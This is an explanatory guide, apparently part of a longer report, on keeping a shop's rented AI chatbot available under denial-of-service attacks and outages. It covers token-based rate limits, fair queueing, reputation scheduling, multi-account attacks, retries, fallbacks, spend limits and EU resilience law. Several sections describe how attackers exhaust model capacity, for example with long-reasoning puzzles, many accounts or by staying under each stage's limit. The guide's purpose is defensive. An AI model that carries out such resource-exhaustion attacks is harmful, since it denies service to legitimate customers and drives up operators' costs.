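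Some methods only encourage shorter reasoning. Gu and colleagues report that asking models to reason concisely cut responses by about 48%, and that CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights, shortened reasoning on school mathematics from 741 to 225 tokens. Both methods reduce the tokens used in normal requests, but neither guarantees a maximum. The model may not follow an instruction to be concise, and a customer may be able to remove it.

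### Why counting requests fails

Many services enforce rate limits with a token bucket. The "tokens" in the name are permits, not pieces of text, so "credits" is clearer here. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to *B* credits and refills at *R* credits a minute. A request spends credits and has to wait, or fails, if too few are left. In *t* minutes, a customer can spend at most

*B* + *R* × *t*.

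Suppose the shop gives each visitor a full bucket of 10 credits, refills it at 10 credits a minute, and deducts one credit per question. In ten minutes, a visitor can ask 110 questions. If each question uses 1,500 tokens of input and 200 of output, the total is 187,000 tokens. If the shop hasn't limited answer length and each answer runs to 20,000 tokens, the same 110 questions use 2,365,000 tokens, nearly 13 times as many.

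Suppose each token uses one credit, and the bucket size and refill rate are both 17,000. An ordinary visitor can still ask 110 questions in ten minutes, but an attacker can get only eight of the long answers before running out of credits.

An answer's length is unknown until it is finished, so the server can reserve credits for the longest allowed answer at the start and refund what the answer doesn't use. With an output limit of 1,000 tokens, it would reserve 2,500 credits for a parcel question and refund 800. If the server charges only afterwards, a customer can start many long answers before the first charge arrives, so the server also needs a limit on concurrent requests.

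Large providers usually limit both requests and tokens per minute. These limits vary by model and account and can change at short notice, so the shop should plan around the ones shown in its own account.

### Sharing the queue

Rate limits apply even when the server is idle. Fair queueing applies only when customers compete, so it wastes less capacity. Wang and colleagues mention the Virtual Token Counter, an algorithm that shares a language model server in proportion to the work each customer receives. It works as follows:

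1. The server keeps a counter for each customer.
2. When the batch has room, the scheduler takes the next request from the waiting customer with the lowest counter.
3. The server adds the request's input tokens to that customer's counter, then adds output tokens as the model writes them. Output tokens usually count for more because they take more time.
4. When a customer returns after a quiet period, the server raises their counter to at least the lowest one among the customers already waiting. Otherwise they could save up idle time and then monopolise the server.

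Suppose output tokens count double and both counters start at zero. An attacker's request with 100 tokens of input and 5,000 of output adds 10,100 to the attacker's counter. A parcel question with 1,500 tokens of input and 200 of output adds 1,900 to the shop's. The shop can therefore get about six answers before the attacker's next request has priority. The scheduler does not need to predict how long an answer will be.

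Fair queueing doesn't take memory from requests already running. Wang and colleagues expect it to remove most of the queueing delay that Fill and Squeeze causes, but not the slower output for customers whose answers have started. They also warn that strict fairness can starve legitimate customers with long documents. Skip-ahead admission carries a similar risk, because small requests can keep taking the memory that a large one is waiting for. The scheduler can prevent this by reserving memory for any request that has waited too long.

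A memory quota directly limits how much of the cache each customer can use. If the Qwen3-8B server's cache can hold 170,000 tokens and each customer may use 17,000, no single customer can fill it. But a customer with a 20,000-token document can't use the service for it, even when the cache is empty.

### A scheduler that learns from past requests

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines limits with detection. Each user has a separate queue and a reputation score. After each response, the system compares its running time, processor use, memory use and length with those of ordinary requests, and adjusts the user's score. The server gives priority to users with high scores and sets a lower soft limit on response length for users with low scores. Beyond that limit, it makes the end-of-sequence token more likely.

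The paper reports that PD3F improved honest users' access to the service by up to 500% during an AutoDoS attack, compared with serving requests in order of arrival. Compared with taking turns between users, the improvement was about 200%, so taking turns by itself roughly doubled honest throughput without judging any request.

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that PD3F preserves normal performance when there is no attack holds for most of the six models they tested. On Llama 70B, however, throughput for honest users was 40% lower than when requests were served in order of arrival. Its detector classified the three attacks tested almost perfectly, but it was not tested on ReasoningBomb. New users start with a fresh score, so an attacker with a poor reputation has a reason to open another account.

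### Attackers with many accounts

Per-customer limits are less effective against an attacker with several accounts. Ten accounts with the memory quota above can together fill the cache. Under fair queueing, an attacker who holds nine of the ten accounts waiting for service gets 90% of the service.

In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues simulated this problem for a cloud model that receives difficult images from devices. Each source had a bucket of five credits that refilled at 0.69 credits a second, which allowed about 46 images in the first minute. The attackers split themselves into 250 identities, which together could send about 11,600 images in that minute, while the cloud model could process only about 2,200.

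None of the attacker's identities looked suspicious, because each sent the cloud an average of only one image every ten seconds, while an honest device sent nearly one every two seconds. A stricter limit on each source would therefore have affected honest devices first.

The researchers protected devices with verified accounts by reserving part of the queue for them and serving them first. Only 0.1% of images from these devices took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% of images from honest devices without verified accounts. The researchers then added one bucket shared by all unverified devices, which refilled at about 15 credits a second.

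According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the global bucket cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. It also raised the share of honest unverified requests that the cloud rejected from 2.8% to 52.1%.

The second figure follows from the sending rates. The 13 honest unverified devices sent about six images a second and the attackers sent 25, but the bucket admitted only 15 of these roughly 31 images. It treated them all alike, so it rejected about half of each group's images. If the attackers sent 50 a second, it would reject nearly three-quarters of the honest images. The global limit thus protects the cloud model and the verified customers, but an attacker can still deny service to everyone else.

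Rejecting requests lowered the estimated accuracy for all honest users only from 89.7% to 85.5%, because the device had already produced its own answer. For a chatbot without a second model, the same policy would give half of the affected customers an error message.

Verification helps only if new identities are hard to get. Wang and colleagues note that limits per legal entity or payment method are harder to evade than limits per account. The shop could link its limits to customer logins or order numbers. Limits per network address are easier to set up, but they can lock out an office or mobile network whose users share one address.

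### When every stage stays within its limit

Suppose the shop's chatbot searches its documents, checks the question with a guardrail, reads the prompt, writes an answer and checks that too. If each of these five steps has a ten-second timeout, a request can take nearly 50 seconds without timing out. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can deliberately stay under every step's limit while overloading the whole system. As with budgets for agents, the remedy is a single allowance that all the steps share. If the shop allows 15 seconds in total and the search takes six, the other four steps have nine seconds between them.

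Limits for each customer don't guarantee a safe total either. If every visitor may use 17,000 tokens a minute and the provider allows the shop 500,000, then 30 visitors using their full allowance would exceed the shop's quota. Dividing the quota equally among everyone who might visit would make each share too small for a single question. The shop therefore has to set individual limits that add up to more than its quota, much as airlines sell more tickets than they have seats, and decide in advance whom to serve first when demand exceeds the quota. It could reserve 200,000 tokens a minute for customers with a recent order and let all other visitors compete for the remaining 300,000. A flood of anonymous questions would then shut out people who are only browsing, but about 117 customers a minute could still ask where their parcels are.

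## Keeping an application usable when its AI fails

The shop rents its model, so it can't patch the provider's servers or add accelerators to them, but it can decide what its customers see when the model is slow, unreachable or too expensive. Most of the measures work the same way whether the cause is an attack, a popular launch or a network fault, which helps because the shop often won't know the cause.

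### Deciding what must keep working

The shop can start by listing what customers use the chatbot for and identifying which of those tasks need a language model. Answering a question about a parcel, for example, requires a record from the delivery company, and the model only makes the question easier to ask.

| Task | If the AI fails | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a parcel | Must keep working | A status page |
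| Cancelling an order or asking for a refund | Must keep working | A form that staff process |
| Asking whether a snack contains nuts | Must keep working, may slow down | An approved product sheet, or an employee |
| Choosing between two products | May slow down | Ordinary search |
| Personal recommendations | May be switched off | None |

Amazon Web Services' *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* aims to keep an application working when a component it depends on fails. A hard dependency is one that the application can't work without. The chatbot can become one by accident if the order page waits for the chat window to load before showing anything, because a stalled AI provider then also keeps customers from seeing their parcel status. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* recommends testing what happens both when a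 non-essential component is unavailable and when it never responds.

### How long to wait

A timeout is the longest the shop's software will wait before giving up. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* suggests choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, which cut off requests that would have succeeded. For a rate of 0.1%, the timeout would be the delay that 99.9% of requests normally stay within. If 99.9% of the chatbot's answers begin within four seconds, a four-second limit on the first token would wrongly end about two of the shop's 2,000 daily questions. The shop also needs to limit the time between tokens and the total time for an answer, because an answer can start promptly and then stall.

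A timeout that is far too long can turn a small fault into a large one. In an example from Google, a group of servers has 1,000 slots and receives 1,000 requests a second, each taking 0.1 seconds, so about 100 slots are busy. Then 5% of requests start to hang. With a 100-second timeout, the hanging requests alone would need 5,000 slots, and the servers could handle only about 20% of traffic. With a one-second timeout, the hanging requests would need only 50 slots, and the other requests would be unaffected.

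If the timeout is too short, a slight slowdown makes nearly every request fail, and the software then resends them all. The shop should also cancel a request it has given up on, if the provider allows it, because the model may otherwise keep writing an answer that nobody will read.

### Retries that make an overload worse

Retrying a failed request often works if the fault was brief and random, but if the provider is overloaded, retries add to the load. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients resend a second later along with 10,100 new ones. The server then rejects 200, and then 300, although the rate of new requests hasn't changed. The overload can also continue after a surge in traffic ends. If a service crashes at 11,000 requests a second and only 10% of its servers are healthy, traffic may have to fall to about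 1,000 requests a second before it recovers.

The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure and to add some randomness, called jitter. One common rule for retry number *k* is

wait = a random time between 0 and the smaller of *M* and *b* × 2ᵏ⁻¹.

If *b* is one second and *M* is 20 seconds, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 20 seconds. Without the random part, customers whose requests failed together would all retry at once.

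Waiting spreads retries out but doesn't limit their number, and several layers of software may each be retrying. AWS calculates that five layers making three attempts each can multiply the load on the last one by 243. Anthropic's official software libraries retry twice by default, for three attempts in total. If the shop's server and its chat window also make three attempts each, one question can become 27 requests. The shop should retry in only one layer, switch off retries in the others and set a retry budget, which caps retries at, for example, ten a minute however many requests fail.

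The software also has to recognise errors that won't clear quickly. Anthropic returns error code 429 both for ordinary rate limits, which pass quickly, and for some spending limits, which can last until the next month. OpenAI does the same, according to its *Spend limits*. A program that checks only the code may keep retrying for days.

A hostile puzzle that kept the model reasoning until the timeout will probably do so again if the application retries it, so three attempts could triple the computing time the attack uses. It is also safer not to retry once the model has begun to answer. Each refund needs a unique reference number so that a retry can't pay the customer twice.

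### Circuit breakers and simpler answers

A circuit breaker stops calling the provider once errors pass a threshold, then sends an occasional trial request to see whether the service has recovered. AWS is wary of circuit breakers because they add a second mode that is hard to test and can slow recovery, so it prefers retry budgets. But a retry budget doesn't help a customer waiting on a first attempt, while a circuit breaker can send that customer to the parcel page immediately.

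If the breaker counts every timeout, a single attacker could switch off the chatbot for everyone by sending it hard puzzles. The shop can reduce this risk by tripping the breaker only when failures affect many different logged-in customers.

While the breaker is open, the shop can use stored answers to common questions, such as how long customers have to return an item. These answers go out of date, and the shop must never reuse one that contains a particular customer's details. Simple rules can recognise an order number and show the order's status.

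A fallback can also overload the system it relies on. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* recounts an outage at Amazon around 2001. Its web servers showed delivery speeds from a cache, a store of recent results, and queried the main database directly if the cache failed. After this had worked for months, all the caches failed at about the same time, and the direct queries locked up the database. This took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide, which used the same database. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing delivery speeds.

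Amazon now almost never uses fallbacks, whereas Google recommends giving users lower-quality results that take less computing when load is heavy. But both companies warn that code which rarely runs is likely to fail when someone needs it. If a fallback is unavoidable, AWS advises using it all the time. The shop can answer parcel questions by rule every day and send only other questions to the model, which keeps the rules in working order and lowers the bill. The shop should also copy parcel records into its own database regularly, so that a rush of customers doesn't overload the delivery company.

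### Handing customers to people

Staff can replace the chatbot for only a small share of customers. About 83 questions arrive in an average hour. If one employee can handle 12 an hour, the shop would need seven employees to keep up. With three on duty, 47 more people would be waiting after each hour. After a four-hour outage, clearing the backlog would take them over five hours, even if nobody else wrote in.

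The shop should therefore reserve staff for refunds and safety questions, and let other customers leave a message. An attacker can fill the staff queue as easily as the chatbot's, and an employee's time costs far more than tokens. Asking for a valid order number before the handover keeps out most automated messages.

Reserving capacity for customers with recent orders, as described earlier, helps when the chatbot is only partly available. If the shop still has to reject some customers, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* mentions giving the errors to the same group of users each time. Suppose the chatbot has to reject 20% of messages and a conversation takes five messages. Only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of conversations finish without an error if it rejects messages at random, compared with 80% if it rejects the same 20% of customers throughout.

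### Adding a second provider

Suppose two providers are each available 99.5% of the time. Each is then down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, the share of time when both are down is

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025,

which gives a combined availability of 99.9975% and about 13 minutes of downtime a year.

In general, the chance that both providers are down at once is the chance that the first is down multiplied by the chance that the second is down *when the first is*. If that conditional chance is 10% instead of 0.5%, combined availability falls to 99.95%, or about 4.4 hours of downtime a year. This is 20 times the downtime expected if failures were independent, but still 90% less than with a single provider.

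Providers may fail together because they rent capacity from the same cloud or depend on the same networks. Parad, in *How when AWS was down, we were not*, describes an October outage in one AWS region that began with a fault in its address system and affected Disney+, Lyft and many other unrelated companies. Some shared suppliers are easy to overlook, such as Cloudflare, which handles web traffic and, according to Anthropic's documentation, rejects oversized requests before they reach Anthropic's servers. If Cloudflare failed, a shop whose website also runs through it could lose the site and the model at once.

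The coding tool Cursor uses several AI providers but was still disrupted during the outages of September 3, 2026. It blamed simultaneous problems with Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Nobody has established a common cause, though Grok's owner attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

Redirected demand can make the second provider fail even if it shares nothing with the first. When a large provider goes down, many businesses switch to its rivals within minutes. In Google's example, a group of servers handling 1,000 requests a second receives 1,200 after another group fails. It then completes far fewer than 1,000. The shop's quota with the second provider may also be too small for its full traffic.

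Hostile requests move to the second provider along with legitimate ones. If the shop automatically resends a puzzle that timed out, it may pay both providers for the same puzzle. The software that chooses between providers can also fail. If it is down 0.1% of the time, it adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year, more than the shared failures in the example above.

A second provider also means another contract, another company receiving customers' data and another model to test with the shop's instructions. Sending the backup provider about 10% of ordinary questions every day would reveal an expired key or a badly adapted prompt before the backup is needed. The effort may not be worthwhile for a small shop with a good parcel page, but it makes more sense for a business whose product is the AI itself.

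### Falling back to a model on the phone

A model on the customer's phone keeps working when the provider fails or the phone has no signal. It is less likely than a second cloud service to fail along with the provider. According to International Business Times, some commentators recommended local models after the September outages, though they offered no measurements.

The benefit of an on-device model depends on what customers ask. Without a connection, the phone can explain the returns policy from a stored copy but can't find out where a parcel is. If only the AI provider is down, the phone can fetch the order record from the shop and explain it, but an order-status page would do this more reliably. Website visitors without the app get no help from the on-device model.

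Answering occasional questions on the phone uses little battery. If a language model drew 6.3 watts, like the image classifier in the phone tests described earlier, a 20-second answer would use about 0.2% of a 4,600 mAh battery. Download size is a bigger obstacle, since few people want a shopping app with a two-gigabyte model. Using the phone's built-in model avoids the download, but older phones may not have one, and the app may reach its usage quota. A smaller model will also make more mistakes, so the app should let it explain a refund rule but not approve a refund. Runtimes also have security flaws, and each fix has to reach customers' phones.

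A travel app that translates menus has a much stronger case for a local fallback model, because its users often have no connection and a rough translation is better than none. The app could use the local model every day for easy text, which would also test the fallback regularly.

### Protecting keys without causing an outage

The shop should keep its API keys on its own server, in a system built for storing secrets, and never in the mobile app or web page, where anyone can extract them. Using separate keys for the chatbot, testing and other tools lets the shop cancel a stolen key without stopping everything else.

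Replacing keys regularly limits how long a thief can use a stolen one, but a mistake in the process can shut down the chatbot. Anthropic's service rejects requests with an expired or revoked key, so an outage caused by a forgotten expiry date can look like an attack. In a routine change, the shop should create the new key, switch to it, and check that it works before revoking the old one, because new keys can fail. International Business Times reports that Google had trouble with newly created keys during the September outages.

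If someone is running up charges on a stolen key, the shop should revoke it at once, even if the chatbot stops for a few minutes. A tested spare key shortens the interruption.

### Spending limits and spending alerts

OpenAI offers two spending controls. A spend alert sends a message but lets requests continue. A hard limit makes requests fail once the month's recorded spending reaches a chosen amount, although a little extra usage can get through first. Older budgets could mislead people who wanted a cap. A post in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation for a monthly budget that only triggered alerts.

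At the earlier example rates, the shop's chatbot costs about $63 a month, while a thief could spend up to $2 a minute. At that rate, with a hard limit of $200 and nothing yet spent, the chatbot would stop after 100 minutes. If that happened on the second of the month, it would stay off for the rest of the month unless someone raised the limit.

An alert based on the monthly total would give little warning. The shop normally spends about nine cents an hour, so an alert at $1 an hour would rarely go off by accident, but the thief would spend that much in 30 seconds. Billing data can arrive late, but the shop can estimate its spending from the tokens in its own requests. That estimate won't include what a thief spends by using the key elsewhere, so the shop should compare it with the provider's total. A growing gap suggests a stolen key.

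The shop should set a hard limit, because a day without its chatbot would do less harm than a bill it can't pay. A hospital that uses a model to route urgent messages might reasonably choose spending alerts instead, but someone has to be on duty to act on them. A limit on the whole organisation stops every project at once when it is reached. OpenAI also lets customers set limits for individual projects, so a runaway test doesn't have to use up the chatbot's budget.

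### What to monitor, and how to test it

Besides the 99th-percentile delay, the shop should track tokens per answer, tool calls per task, refusals and spending per hour. It should also track how often its software retries or uses a fallback, because successful retries can hide a worsening fault from customers. Google warns that a rise in retries may look like a symptom of an outage while making the outage worse. Anthropic attaches an identifier to every response, and saving these identifiers makes it easier to ask the company about a particular failure.

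A load test with ordinary questions won't show how the chatbot copes with an attack. The hostile part of the test should include:

- questions that need very long answers
- bursts from many anonymous visitors
- a tool that keeps asking for another call
- documents that cause refusals

The tests should measure how many ordinary customers still get an answer in time. The shop can run most of them against a fake provider, which avoids a large bill and doesn't disturb the real provider's other customers. The fake provider should sometimes reject requests, sometimes never reply and sometimes break off mid-answer. Anthropic notes that an error can arrive after the server has reported success, so software that checks only the first response code will miss it. The shop still needs a small test with the real model, because a fake provider can't show how long the real model will reason. A thousand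 20,000-token answers would cost about $30. The shop should first check that the provider's terms allow the test.

Google recommends increasing the load, both gradually and suddenly, until something breaks, and then returning the load to normal. The last step shows whether the chatbot recovers by itself or stays overloaded because of retries and a full queue.

### Who has a legal duty to stay available

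No general EU rule requires an ordinary shop to keep its chatbot running. The EU's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements only for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance". The article lists poisoned data and deceptive inputs but not requests that exhaust capacity. "Performance" plausibly covers a deliberate slowdown, but the text doesn't make this clear.

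These duties fall mainly on the system's provider, meaning whoever develops it or sells it under their own name. A team that builds a hiring tool on a model that another company runs is normally the tool's provider.

The requirements don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Under the same regulation, AI used solely for user assistance unrelated to safety isn't a "safety component", so a shop's chatbot is even less likely to count as high-risk.

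The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, explicitly requires protection against denial-of-service attacks. High-risk AI systems that meet its conditions will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

Banks, insurers and investment firms have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts and report major incidents in three stages, as Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027* explains. A chatbot therefore belongs in a bank's resilience planning even when another company supplies the model. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual DORA report, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026).

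DORA also lets EU regulators directly supervise technology companies on which the financial sector depends. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list on November 18, 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it has 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The names published by PwC Legal don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Under the 2025 list, a bank therefore relies on a supervised supplier if it reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud but not if it buys directly from Anthropic, though the bank's own duties are the same either way.

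The main law for other critical sectors is the NIS2 directive. It applies mostly to medium-sized and large organisations in fields such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, and requires them to manage security risks, plan for continuity and report serious incidents. A separate directive on critical entities applies to organisations that national governments designate as essential, and also covers physical disruption. Each country implements both directives through its own laws, so the details differ. NIS2 usually doesn't cover a shop that sells its own goods online, but it does cover large online marketplaces and large parcel companies.
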